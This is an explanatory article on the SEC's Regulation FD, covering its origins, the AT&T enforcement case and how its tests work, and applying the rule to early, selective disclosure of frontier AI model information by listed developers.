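# Regulation FD and early access to frontier AI models: who should be told first

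## Why selective disclosure was restricted, and how AI developers share information

Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") is a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule that took effect in October 2000. It restricts selective disclosure, which means giving important unpublished information to some people outside an organisation but not to the public. It applies to issuers, the companies that register securities with the SEC or file reports with it.

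Companies that build advanced AI models tell outside testers, business partners and sometimes governments about a new model before they tell the public. In 2000, the SEC had to settle a dispute about a similar choice, over who hears first and what those people can do with the head start.

### Closed calls in the 1990s

A listed company often follows its quarterly results with a conference call, in which managers discuss the figures and the company's prospects and answer questions. For most of the 1990s, the participants were securities analysts, who research companies and publish advice on their shares, and large investors such as fund managers. Most companies barred reporters and individual investors, as the Holmes Report's *Companies Should Open Conference Calls to All* noted at the time. Those left out got the news later, through analysts' reports and the financial press.

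By the end of the 1990s, a company could put a call on the internet for roughly $500 to $1,000, according to *Open Versus Closed Conference Calls* (Bushee, Matsumoto and Miller, 2003), so cost was no longer much of an excuse for keeping calls closed. Yet only 55% of the companies in the paper's sample, which ran from March 1999 to June 2000, let everyone listen. Companies with many shareholders for their size tended to open their calls. Those that large institutions owned and many analysts followed tended to keep them closed, as did those with a lot of intangible assets, which make accounts harder to read. Managers commonly feared that amateurs would overreact to what they heard. When calls were open, small investors did trade more, as measured by trades of under $10,000, and prices swung more. Investors may have been overreacting, or they may have been using information that they would otherwise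 have received too late, and the trading data are not enough to tell which.

Outside of calls, some companies privately warned favoured analysts or investors that earnings would disappoint, and whoever heard the warning could sell before the price fell. The SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), the release that adopted Regulation FD, cited more than a dozen press stories on the practice, including one about a possible leak of weak sales figures at the clothing retailer Abercrombie & Fitch. The agency added that not every story necessarily involved material information, meaning information that a reasonable investor would probably consider important in deciding whether to trade.

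### Why insider trading law seldom applied

Many individual investors thought this was insider trading and told the SEC they were surprised that the law did not already forbid it. Early decisions, above all *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1968), had seemed to require that traders have equal access to company information. The Supreme Court moved away from that idea in *Chiarella v. United States* (1980) and, more importantly, in *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), which concerned a company insider who had passed information to an analyst.

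Kobi's *Wall Street v. Main Street* sets out the three requirements for tipping liability under *Dirks*. The insider must breach a duty to the company by passing on material unpublished information, the recipient must know of the breach, and the insider must benefit personally from the disclosure. The third requirement was the obstacle to holding people liable for selective disclosure. A finance director might tell an analyst that the quarter is going badly, hoping the news will spread gradually and the share price won't fall suddenly. The director has gained nothing personally and may sincerely think the conversation served shareholders. Without a personal benefit, the director is not liable for tipping, and so neither is the analyst, nor are the analyst's clients who sell that afternoon.

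Courts may infer a benefit when the insider receives something of value in return, or gives the information to a relative or friend who trades. The Supreme Court reaffirmed that reading in *Salman v. United States* (2016, summarised by Justia), a case about an investment banker whose brother passed his tips along. Neither description fits an ordinary briefing of an analyst very well. In 1991 the SEC tried to stretch the idea, alleging that a corporate official named Phillip Stevens had briefed analysts to protect and enhance his own reputation, and that this was benefit enough, but the case settled. In *Fallout from Regulation FD* (2000), a speech given two months after the SEC voted on the rule, Laura Unger, the commissioner who voted against it, counted one selective disclosure case brought by the agency before *Dirks*, and one settled case and a dozen or so investigations since.

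The Court in *Dirks* also protected analysts because it saw value in their work. It said they "ferret out and analyze" information, and it thought that what they learned could not, by its nature, reach every shareholder at once. By 2000, webcasts had weakened the second point, and the SEC stressed that companies no longer needed analysts to carry their news to the market.

The SEC could have brought test cases and asked the courts to revisit the benefit requirement, but it decided to write a new rule. Its *Written Statement Concerning Regulation Fair Disclosure* (2001), prepared for a congressional committee, explains that a rule could go through public comment and address the practice directly, without calling it fraud. The rule was arguably also milder for companies, because a string of successful fraud prosecutions would have frightened executives far more than a duty to publish.

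### The SEC's reasons and the main objection

The SEC's first reason for restricting selective disclosure was to protect investor confidence. People who see a share price drop and learn why only afterwards conclude that other investors have better information. If enough of them stay out of the market, shares become harder to trade and companies pay more to raise capital.

The other worry was that selective access would bias analysts. At the adoption meeting, SEC chairman Arthur Levitt argued that some managers used information as a commodity to win analysts' favour, and that analysts felt pressure to report favourably so that the information kept coming (Levitt, 2000, *Opening Statement of Chairman Arthur Levitt*). An analyst who wrote something critical might be left out of the next call. Unlike unfair trading profits, this pressure harms everyone who reads the analyst's report, including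 people who never trade against a better-informed investor.

Analysts also worked for firms that sold investment banking services to the companies under review. This conflict of interest may have biased their judgement more than selective disclosure did, and a disclosure rule does not address it. Levitt (1999) spent longer on it than on selective disclosure in *Quality Information*, the speech in which he called selective disclosure a "stain on our markets". He quoted an internal memo in which one such firm demanded "no negative comments about our clients".

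Nearly 6,000 people and organisations commented on the proposal, most of them individual investors who supported it. Large brokerage firms generally opposed it, mainly on the grounds that companies would say less. An executive on the telephone would have to judge immediately whether a remark was material, and one who was unsure would be safer not having the conversation. Unger shared this fear and added that companies which disliked talking to analysts could now use the rule as an excuse not to. She also thought the rule was unnecessary. By August 2000, 61% of companies in an industry survey were already webcasting their analyst calls, and one listing service reported that 70% of companies holding earnings calls admitted individuals, up from 25% early the previous year.

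Those are large changes in a short time, and they are the best evidence on Unger's side. The SEC replied that persuasion had evidently not been enough, because all the press reports it had cited dated from after its commissioners began complaining in public, and some from after it had proposed the rule. A simpler reply is that a finance director can open the quarterly call to the public and still ring one analyst the week before. The SEC's evidence on the size of the problem was weaker. It admitted that nobody could measure a practice that happens in private, and it relied on news stories, surveys of company staff, its own experience and the strength of investors' feeling. Neither side had data on whether companies would say less under the rule, which researchers could study only once it was in force.

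The SEC added protections in response to the objection. Private investors cannot sue for fraud on the basis of a Regulation FD violation alone, and the SEC must show that the company's representative knew, or was reckless in not knowing, that the information was material and unpublished. *Regulation Fair Disclosure Revisited* (Unger, 2001) records that the commissioners adopted the rule on 10 August 2000 by three votes to one.

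### From any outsider to those likely to trade

The biggest change between the proposal and the final rule was in which recipients the rule covered. The December 1999 draft covered disclosure to "any person or persons outside the issuer". Taken literally, this wording would have required a manufacturer that told a supplier about an unannounced product, or a bank that told its regulator about a large loss, to make the news public at the same time if it was material.

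Lawyers' associations and industry groups objected that the draft would interfere with companies' routine dealings with customers, suppliers, strategic partners and government regulators. News organisations and credit rating agencies asked for exemptions, and the securities industry's trade body suggested one for government recipients. The SEC decided to list the people to whom the restriction applies, rather than keep the broad rule and add exceptions. Three of the four groups are market professionals: brokers and dealers; investment advisers and large institutional managers; and investment funds, including hedge funds. The fourth is any holder of the company's securities who could foreseeably trade on the information. The SEC chose these groups because they can be expected to trade on a tip or advise others who will, and it saw such trading as the harm.

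The SEC also narrowed the rule to cover only disclosures by a company's senior officials and by staff who regularly deal with market professionals or shareholders. A store manager who tells an analyst that business is slow does not ordinarily trigger the rule.

In outline, Regulation FD applies when an issuer, or someone acting for it, discloses material unpublished information about the issuer or its securities to a market professional or to a shareholder likely to trade on it. The issuer must disclose the same information to the public simultaneously if the selective disclosure was intentional, and promptly if it was not. The current text, in the eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure*, exempts disclosures to recipients who owe the issuer a duty of confidence, meaning a legal or agreed obligation to keep the information secret.

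The narrowed rule left out regulators, partners and journalists because the SEC did not expect them to trade on what they learned through their work, and because covering them would have obstructed ordinary business. If one of them did trade, the law against misusing information obtained in confidence would probably apply. The SEC never decided that these groups had a better claim than the public to hear first, because it did not need to do so to regulate securities markets.

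### How word of a frontier model spreads

In AI, regulators and partners tend to be among the first to hear about new models. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Its main public account of a new model is usually a system card, which reports what the model can do, what risks it poses and how the developer tested it. The contents vary widely. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared recent documents from five leading developers and found the most extensive safety sections in OpenAI's report on GPT-5, which covered attempts by several outside organisations to make the model misbehave. In a wider set of 100 reports, technical categories appeared in more than 90%, while the categories most critical to safety often appeared in fewer than half.

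Outside testing of this kind normally requires access before launch. The testers may be private companies, academics or government safety institutes, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on how much they reveal, describes the usual stages of release. The model goes first to employees, then to trusted outside testers, then to a limited group of users or a few products and countries, and finally to everyone. Google's published stages are internal testing, trusted external testers and then a small share of users, such as subscribers to its most expensive plan. Google also runs extra checks before under-18s get access. Only seven of the developers in the index disclosed their release stages.

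The practice goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. It held back the larger versions at first because it feared that people would use them to produce fake news or impersonate others in email. OpenAI meant the delay to give researchers time to look for misuse and the public time to adjust. Meanwhile, four research organisations, including a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute, studied the model under partnerships. Partners signed a non-commercial legal agreement, used a secure interface to the larger models, or both, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019).

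Frontier AI developers now give governments some information that they do not publish. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to publish reports on a model's capabilities, risk assessments and outside evaluations, and also to submit summaries of their internal assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes public documents, such as system cards, from the private periodic reports that SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI require. So an official may know things about a model that its users do not, even after its launch.

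Both of the SEC's worries partly apply to early access to AI models. A business partner with early access can build products while its competitors wait. A tester who hopes to see the next model has a reason to be gentle about this one, much as an analyst did who wanted a place on the next call. One difference favours the AI developers, which is that a tester who finds a dangerous flaw before release may protect the people who were kept waiting, whereas an analyst's early warning helped the analyst's clients at the expense of whoever bought their shares. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a head start protects others or puts them at a disadvantage. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting AI tests, would have developers state which audiences received results at each stage and what that sequence implies for governance. Even with such a record, someone has to decide whether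 telling testers, governments and partners first is justified by what they do with the time, or whether it gives a few organisations an unfair advantage without holding anyone accountable.

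## How to test a disclosure against Regulation FD

Regulation FD takes up only four short sections of the federal code (17 CFR 243.100 to 243.103), and a company can check a disclosure against it with seven questions:

1. Did the speaker act for the company?
2. Did a market professional, or a shareholder likely to trade, hear it?
3. Was the information material?
4. Was it nonpublic?
5. Did the speaker know that it was both, or recklessly fail to notice?
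6. Did the recipient have to keep it secret?
7. Did the company tell the public in time, and by a method that reaches investors generally?

The company does not have to publish the information if it was trivial or already public, or if the recipient had to keep it secret. Otherwise, how quickly the company must publish depends on what the speaker knew.

Courts have said little about these questions, because nearly every company that the SEC has accused has settled. Judge Paul Engelmayer discussed them most fully in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. AT&T, Inc.* (2022). At the start of 2016, AT&T's revenue had fallen short of the consensus, the average of analysts' forecasts, for two quarters in a row. By March, the consensus for the new quarter was more than $1 billion above the company's own estimate, largely because customers were keeping their phones longer. According to the SEC, three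 investor relations employees, Christopher Womack, Kent Evans and Michael Black, then called analysts at 20 firms and privately gave them internal figures so that they would lower their forecasts. The analysts lowered them, and AT&T's reported revenue beat the final consensus by 0.1%.

Both sides asked Engelmayer for summary judgment, a ruling in their favor without a trial. He could grant it only if no reasonable jury could find for the other side, so most of his conclusions are about what a jury could find, though no jury ever heard the case.

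### Who spoke and who heard

The three AT&T employees acted for the company because they regularly talked to analysts as part of their jobs. If a senior manager tells a junior employee to make a selective disclosure, the SEC holds the manager responsible.

Someone who leaks information in breach of a duty to the company, for example by selling it, does not count as acting for the company. AT&T argued that this exception covered every knowing disclosure of secret information, since any employee who makes one must be breaching a duty to the employer. Engelmayer disagreed because the obligation to tell the whole market whatever one analyst is told comes from Regulation FD, not from a general duty employees owe their employer. Womack, Evans and Black were also doing what their superiors wanted, and those superiors believed it would benefit AT&T.

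A disclosure meets the rule's test for recipients if even one of them is a market professional or a shareholder likely to trade, according to the SEC's 2013 report on a Facebook post by Netflix's chief executive. Including thousands of ordinary readers does not exempt the disclosure if the whole group is still not the general public. The company's motive is also irrelevant, so an executive can trigger the rule without meaning to favour anyone.

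### Whether the information was material

Regulation FD does not define "material". The SEC relied on the definition courts already used, from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). In 1969 National Industries bought 34% of TSC from its founder and his family, placed five nominees on TSC's board, and then offered to buy all of TSC's assets. A TSC shareholder complained that the document asking shareholders to approve the deal omitted facts about National's control and whether the terms were fair.

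The appeals court held that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, because managers who feared lawsuits would bury shareholders in trivial information. It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. The fact need not be important enough to change the vote. Courts apply the same standard to decisions to buy or sell shares, and often ask whether the fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available.

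Materiality is harder to judge for events that may never happen. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), Basic had been discussing a merger with Combustion Engineering since late 1976 and publicly denied it three times before announcing the deal in December 1978. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. The Supreme Court said to weigh the probability that the event will happen against its magnitude, meaning its significance to the company. It rejected the rule that merger talks are immaterial until the two sides agree on price and structure. Board resolutions, instructions to bankers and direct negotiations between the companies are evidence that a deal is becoming likely.

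Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and investors know nothing about any of the following events:

| Event | Probability | Gain in value if it happens | Probability × gain | Share of company's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, early talks | 10% | $3 billion | $300 million | 3% |
| Takeover, price agreed | 70% | $3 billion | $2.1 billion | 21% |
| New supply contract, almost signed | 95% | $20 million | $19 million | 0.19% |

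When talks begin, the takeover probably won't happen, but news of the talks is still worth about 16 times as much as news of a nearly certain contract. By the time the companies agree on a price, it would be hard to argue that the talks are immaterial.

*Basic* sets no threshold above which the product of the two numbers becomes material, and courts do not do this multiplication. The calculation also depends on what investors already believe. If the financial press has convinced investors that a takeover is 70% likely, an executive who privately confirms that figure reveals much less than the table suggests, although an insider's confirmation is still worth something.

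SEC staff guidance on accounting misstatements lets companies start by assuming that a deviation of less than 5% in an item is unlikely to be material, but they can't rely on that percentage alone. AT&T relied on similar percentages. Revenue from phones and other wireless equipment was less than a tenth of its total revenue, and it estimated that the disclosed figures affected earnings by less than 5%. Engelmayer replied that a small number can matter a great deal in context, and that analysts' forecasts for phone sales were driving the revenue consensus that AT&T was about to miss. A company also can't make information immaterial by disclosing it in small pieces.

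When it adopted the rule, the SEC also listed seven kinds of information that are more likely than others to be material:

- earnings
- mergers, acquisitions and similar deals
- new products or discoveries, and developments with customers or suppliers
- changes in control or management
- a change of auditor, or an auditor's notice that the company can no longer rely on an audit report
- events affecting the company's securities, such as defaults, stock splits and changes in dividends
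- bankruptcy

AT&T pointed out that the list mentions earnings but not revenue. Engelmayer was not persuaded, because nobody can calculate earnings without revenue and the SEC had said the list was not exhaustive.

AT&T had better arguments than this one. Several analysts testified that the company roughly broke even on phones, so selling fewer of them hardly affected profit. And after AT&T announced its previous revenue miss, in January 2016, its shares closed eight cents higher the next day. Engelmayer accepted that a jury could consider both points, but he noted that the same announcement included good news about AT&T's merger with DirecTV, which may have hidden the effect of the miss.

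He gave a lot of weight to how AT&T had treated revenue. The company told staff in training documents that revenue was material, and it tied executives' bonuses partly to it. Shortly before the results came out, the chief financial officer wrote to the chief executive that the company might beat the consensus, "not by much but a beat nonetheless", and the chief executive replied "Good." This evidence is strong but not conclusive, because executives whose bonuses depend on a number will care about it whether or not investors can learn much from it about the company's value.

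### Whether it was already public

Information is nonpublic if the company has not made it available to investors generally. The difficult cases involve an executive who repeats, rephrases or adds to something the company has already said.

*SEC v. Siebel Systems* (2005), the only earlier Regulation FD case that a company had fought to a reported ruling, was about rephrasing public statements in private. The SEC alleged that the software company's finance chief, Kenneth Goldman, had sounded more optimistic about business in private than the company had in public. Judge George Daniels dismissed the case because the complaint did not show that the private remarks were either material or nonpublic. The complaint identified no specific earnings or sales figures, and none of the remarks fell squarely within the SEC's seven categories. Daniels also treated a fact as public if a reasonable investor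 could infer it from what the company had already published. He worried that the SEC's approach could discourage companies from speaking at all.

AT&T tried the same defence. Its chief financial officer, John Stephens, had told a conference on 9 March 2016 that he would not be surprised if the slowdown in phone upgrades continued, and the company said the calls merely directed analysts to that remark. It also argued that anyone could have worked out the upgrade rate, the share of customers buying a new phone in the quarter. The rate had fallen by 1.4 percentage points between the third quarters of 2014 and 2015. Subtracting 1.4 points from the 6.6% rate of early 2015 gives 5.2%, close to the 5% in several analysts' notes of the calls.

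Engelmayer rejected this for two reasons. First, the calculation yields only the upgrade rate, and the SEC alleged that the callers had also disclosed total revenue and equipment revenue. Second, there was no evidence that any analyst had done the calculation before being told the answer. Many analysts adjusted their forecasts after the conference and then lowered them again after a private call, which they would have had little reason to do if the call contained nothing new.

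AT&T next argued that the information became public on 18 March, when the bank UBS published a lower forecast after one of the calls. But UBS presented the forecast as its own. Its readers could not tell that the figures reflected what AT&T had said, and a fact from the company is worth more than an analyst's opinion.

Black also argued that he had given analysts only the average of other analysts' published forecasts. But his own chart put the average upgrade rate at 6.1%, and he told analysts that the "consensus" was about 5%, which was closer to AT&T's internal estimate of 4.7%. A jury could conclude that he was passing on the internal estimate and calling it the consensus.

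The two cases differ mostly in that one concerned tone and the other concerned numbers. After *Siebel*, an executive who describes published results a little more cheerfully in private is probably safe, but one who gives an analyst an unpublished figure is not. Much conduct falls between these examples. In 2002 the SEC criticised Motorola, which had used the word "significant" in public and then privately told analysts what quantity it meant. The SEC's position is that companies cannot avoid the rule with code words or "winks and nods", and that a company probably breaks it by privately telling an analyst that results will be above, below or even in line with forecasts. *Siebel* is consistent with this, but it suggests that the SEC will struggle to prove a case if it can't identify the number the company hinted at.

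### Whether the disclosure was intentional

Under Regulation FD, a disclosure is intentional only if the speaker knew, or was reckless in not knowing, that the information was both material and nonpublic. It isn't enough that the speaker meant to say the words. An executive who reads out a sales figure at a private meeting, reasonably believing that the company published it last week, has made a non-intentional disclosure.

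Recklessness means an extreme departure from ordinary care, much worse than a careless mistake. If the mistake was about whether the information was material, the speaker is liable only if no reasonable person in the same circumstances would have made the same judgement. So a misjudgement that would be reckless in a prepared statement may be excusable in an off-the-cuff answer to an unexpected question.

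This was the one disputed element on which Engelmayer thought the AT&T evidence was fairly balanced. The calls went on for six weeks, and AT&T had trained all three men never to discuss an unpublished number with analysts, whether or not it was material. A law firm's memo used in their training warned against contacting analysts to correct their forecasts. But all three testified that they had not realised the information was material and nonpublic, and the SEC conceded that it had found no message in which any of them expressed discomfort. No analyst had objected either, but that is weak evidence, because analysts who report a company for telling them things can expect it to tell them less, and AT&T's lawyer admitted that these analysts had rarely reported violations in their careers.

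A jury could therefore have gone either way, and Engelmayer sent the case towards trial. It settled three months later.

### Recipients who must keep the secret

Lawyers, investment bankers and accountants are the rule's examples of people who owe the company a duty of confidence. They need secret information to do their work for the company and may not use it for themselves. The rule also excludes some communications made in connection with a securities offering.

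Anyone else can qualify by expressly agreeing to keep the information confidential. For example, a company can approach a large shareholder about a possible merger before announcing it if the shareholder first promises secrecy. A general understanding that analysts are discreet is not enough. The text does not require a written agreement, but a company may later have trouble proving a spoken promise.

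An analyst's duties to an employer are not a substitute for a promise to the company disclosing the information. Wells Fargo told its analysts to contact the compliance department and stop using any material nonpublic information they accidentally received. The policy is sensible, but it is the bank's instruction to its staff, and AT&T could not have treated it as a promise to AT&T.

These exclusions remove only the company's duty to publish. A recipient who accepts information in confidence and then trades on it can still be liable for insider trading.

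### How long the company has

When a disclosure is intentional, the company must tell the public simultaneously, which in practice means publishing before or during the conversation. A company that knowingly tells an analyst something at noon and issues a press release at two o'clock has broken the rule.

For a non-intentional disclosure, the company must publish "promptly", meaning as soon as it reasonably can. It has 24 hours at most, or until the New York Stock Exchange next opens if that is later. The clock starts once a senior official has heard about the disclosure and either realises that the information was material and nonpublic or is reckless in failing to realise it.

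Suppose an investor relations manager gives a fund manager a sales figure on a Wednesday, wrongly but reasonably believing that the company has published it. The finance director hears about the conversation at 7 p.m. New York time that Friday and immediately sees the problem.

- Twenty-four hours later is 7 p.m. on Saturday.
- The next trading day starts at 9.30 a.m. on Monday.
- Monday is later, so the company must publish by 9.30 a.m. on Monday, or by 9.30 a.m. on Tuesday if the exchange is closed on Monday for a holiday.

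The company has at most 62 and a half hours, but it is not entitled to use them all. If it can get a statement ready by Saturday afternoon, it should publish then.

During the week, the 24-hour limit often sets the final deadline. If the finance director learns of the disclosure at 11 a.m. on Tuesday, trading next starts at 9.30 a.m. on Wednesday, but the final deadline is 11 a.m., when the 24 hours end. The fund manager can therefore be ahead of the market for the rest of Tuesday's trading and the first hour and a half of Wednesday's. In the Friday example, the fund manager had the figure for two full days of trading before any senior official knew of the disclosure. Regulation FD ends the head start, sometimes rather late, but does not undo those trades or require the fund to give back its profit.

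### What counts as telling the public

A company can make information public by filing or furnishing a Form 8-K, the SEC's form for reporting important events between regular reports. It can instead use another method, or a combination of methods, reasonably designed to reach the public broadly without excluding anyone.

A Facebook post by Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings, tested the limits of Regulation FD in 2012. Just before 11 a.m. on 3 July, he wrote on his personal page that customers had watched over a billion hours of Netflix in June, the first month they had done so. The page had more than 200,000 subscribers, including analysts, shareholders and reporters. Netflix did not file a Form 8-K or issue a press release about the figure, and it had never told investors to look for company news on Hastings's page. A technology blog picked up the post about an hour later, and the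 mainstream financial press followed after the market closed early at 1 p.m.

Netflix shares were already rising that morning. They gained 16%, from $70.45 at the time of the post to $81.72 at the end of the next trading day. It is unclear how much of the gain the post caused, or whether the figure was material. Netflix charges a fixed subscription, so extra viewing does not directly bring in money, and the company had already mentioned "nearly a billion hours per month" on its blog in June. Three weeks after the post, Netflix reported subscriber numbers at the low end of its forecast, and the shares fell by a quarter in a day.

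The SEC decided not to bring a case because it found uncertainty about how the rule applied to social media, and it published its report as guidance. A company may announce material information on social media if it has told investors in advance which accounts it will use and what kind of information it may post there. Without that notice, an executive's personal page is unlikely to qualify, even if it has many followers.

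The SEC cares more about whether any investor who wants to see an announcement knows where to look than about how many people see it. An executive's personal account with 200,000 subscribers may reach more people than most Form 8-Ks, but investors know to look for a Form 8-K, and trading firms can watch for one automatically. If any executive's personal account might carry company news, investors would have to follow all of them, and those with the most staff would do it best.

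### The free-speech challenge

AT&T also argued that Regulation FD violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech. Courts review such laws with different levels of strictness. Under strict scrutiny, a law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, and few laws survive. Rational-basis review requires only a reasonable connection between the law and its purpose. Under intermediate scrutiny, which lies between the two, a law must directly advance a substantial government interest and burden speech no more than that interest requires.

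AT&T argued for strict scrutiny because the rule depends on the content of what a company says and forces companies to speak. The SEC argued for rational-basis review, which courts use for laws that make advertisers disclose facts to customers. No court had decided the question, as Daniels had dismissed *Siebel* without reaching it.

Engelmayer agreed with AT&T that Regulation FD depends on content, because it covers only material nonpublic information, and that it compels speech. But securities law has many requirements to publish specific facts, such as executives' pay, and courts have upheld them for decades without strict scrutiny. The compulsion is also mild, because Regulation FD only requires a company to repeat to everyone a fact that it has already chosen to tell someone. In the case AT&T relied on, California had made a gas and electricity company include other people's material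 in its newsletter.

The SEC's comparison with advertising did not persuade the judge either, because AT&T's staff were not selling anything on the calls. He did not decide whether rational-basis review or intermediate scrutiny applied, but found that the rule passed even intermediate scrutiny, the stricter of the two. He reasoned that the government has a substantial interest in investors' confidence, that insider trading law does not reach executives who leak information for the company's benefit, and that companies can publish information cheaply and easily.

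One of his reasons, that the rule does not prohibit speech, is formally true but incomplete. An executive who may not tell one analyst something without telling the public will sometimes tell nobody. Brokerage firms raised this objection in 2000, and Daniels expressed the same worry in *Siebel*. The rule may still be worth having even though it discourages some speech.

AT&T also said the rule was too vague to give fair notice of what it forbids. Engelmayer called it "short and exceedingly clear" and pointed out that securities lawyers know the terms well. Yet elsewhere in the opinion he quotes an earlier court's description of materiality as "one of the most unpredictable and elusive concepts" in securities law. The requirement of knowledge or recklessness is probably the better answer to the vagueness complaint, because it protects people who make reasonable mistakes about a vague term.

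Finally, AT&T argued that the SEC had no power to make the rule, because the Supreme Court had refused to require equal access to information unless Congress clearly wanted it. Engelmayer ruled that the power came from the SEC's authority to keep companies' published information reasonably current. He added that Regulation FD does not create a right to equal information, since a company may still withhold information from everyone.

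A single trial judge made this decision, so other courts need not follow it, and no appeals court reviewed it because the case settled. Engelmayer also considered the rule only as applied to AT&T's sales and revenue figures. A company whose selective disclosure involved opinions or political matters would have a somewhat stronger argument, although he thought such cases very unlikely.

### Penalties and recent enforcement

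In December 2022 AT&T agreed to pay $6.25 million, the largest penalty ever in a Regulation FD case according to the SEC's announcement of the settlement (2022). That was about 20 minutes of the company's revenue in the quarter concerned. Womack, Evans and Black agreed to pay $25,000 each. All four accepted court orders not to violate the rule in future, without admitting or denying the allegations.

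Earlier penalties were smaller still. Engelmayer counted 17 actions in roughly the rule's first two decades, and the largest penalties against companies were $1 million each, for the drug maker Schering-Plough in 2003 and the retailer Office Depot in 2010. Publishing the information quickly can help a company. In 2009 the SEC fined a chief financial officer $25,000 but took no action against the company, which had done so and cooperated extensively.

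The SEC may now be less inclined to bring such cases. AT&T hired Paul Atkins, who became the SEC's chairman in April 2025, as an expert witness in its case to argue that the SEC's expert on investor relations had misinterpreted Regulation FD. Carney and Mistry (2026) report in *SEC Retreats from 'Regulation By Enforcement' Approach* that Atkins has said the agency will make policy by proposing rules for public comment, not through enforcement. In *Setting the Tone*, the law firm Armstrong Teasdale expects the SEC to concentrate future cases on offering fraud, financial reporting, market manipulation, insider trading and private markets, and to distinguish clearly between error and fraud. Selective disclosure is not on that list, and it seems a poor fit for these priorities because a Regulation FD violation need not involve fraud.

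Regulation FD could matter more under an SEC proposal from May 2026, which would let listed companies file one half-yearly report in place of three quarterly ones (Reed Smith, *SEC Enforcement Newsletter Q2 2026*, 2026). Companies could still choose to publish first- and third-quarter results on Form 8-K. If a company did not, its managers would know those results for months before investors did, and a private call to an analyst could reveal much more.

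## Whether Regulation FD applies to AI developers

As of December 2026, Regulation FD covers all of the best-known American frontier developers except OpenAI. Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have filed reports with the SEC for many years. xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026, and SpaceX listed its shares in June. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026).

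The Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulation FD* (2021) covers companies with securities registered under section 12 of the Securities Exchange Act, which includes listed companies, and companies that must file regular reports under section 15(d), usually because they have sold securities to the public. OpenAI is not yet in either group. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported that it filed a confidential draft in June, but a draft does not register any shares. By 1 December OpenAI was planning to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

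In the meantime, OpenAI was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately. Regulation FD does not stop the company from showing an unreleased model's test results to one prospective investor and refusing to show them to another. OpenAI cannot legally lie to either investor, because fraud law also covers private share sales.

The definition also excludes foreign private issuers, which are roughly foreign companies that are not mostly owned or run by Americans. The rule therefore does not cover Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, even though its shares are listed in New York.

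### Whether a test result matters to investors

Regulation FD restricts a listed developer only when the information it shares is material, and most test results on a new model probably aren't. The hard cases are results that affect when the developer can launch, what it can sell or how regulators respond.

Anthropic's general warnings to investors don't settle whether a particular test result is material or public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reported that the company's prospectus says its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The prospectus spends 90 pages on risks of all kinds, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Because investors have already read the general warning, a worrying test result has to tell them something more specific to be material. The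 warning doesn't make such a result public, however, because it doesn't disclose that a particular model failed a particular test.

Results about capability may be easier to classify than results about safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If that reading is right, a test of whether a new model can do AI research bears directly on the company's prospects. Mowshowitz also partly attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to models that compared badly with competitors'. Revenue still rose 45% that quarter, to $16.8 billion, but investors who had expected more would have wanted the test results earlier.

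Materiality also depends on the size of the company. Suppose a failed test delays a launch and costs $3 billion in revenue next quarter. That is about 18% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which would be hard to call immaterial. At a company with $100 billion of quarterly revenue from advertising, software and other businesses, it is 3%. The larger company might still have to treat the delay as material if investors were watching its AI business closely, for the same reason AT&T's phone sales mattered. But Alphabet or Microsoft can probably tell an analyst more about a model than Anthropic can.

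SpaceX is somewhere in between, because it also sells rockets and internet access. In June 2026 SOC Investment Group complained to the SEC that SpaceX's filing did not mention that most of xAI's co-founders had left between February and late March, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. SOC had criticised SpaceX before, so its view isn't a neutral measure of what investors care about, but the complaint shows that at least some investors think staffing at the AI unit could affect the value of the whole company.

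### One test result and five recipients

Suppose a listed developer plans to launch a model in four weeks. Its testers find that the model can break into well-defended company networks without human help, and the chief executive decides to delay the launch by three months. The delay will cost about a fifth of next quarter's revenue, so it is material, and nobody outside the company knows about it. The chief executive then deliberately tells one outsider.

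| Recipient | Must the developer tell the public at the same time? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Government safety institute | No | Very little |
| Partner that has promised secrecy | No | The promise does not cover this information |
| Ordinary customer | No | The customer is a bank, broker or fund |
| Journalist | No | The journalist owns shares and seems likely to trade |
| Shareholder likely to trade | Yes | The shareholder first promises secrecy |

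The institute needs no special exemption because it is neither a market professional nor a shareholder. The developer's technical staff would probably send the institute the results, and the rule does not cover disclosures by most such staff.

The partner would usually be outside the rule for the same reason, even without a promise of secrecy. But AI developers' partners are often their investors too. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares, Class N, whose holders are "primarily strategic business partners". Regulation FD covers holders of any of the company's securities, including non-voting shares. If Anthropic could foresee that such a partner would trade on the news, it would have to either get the partner's promise of secrecy or publish the news.

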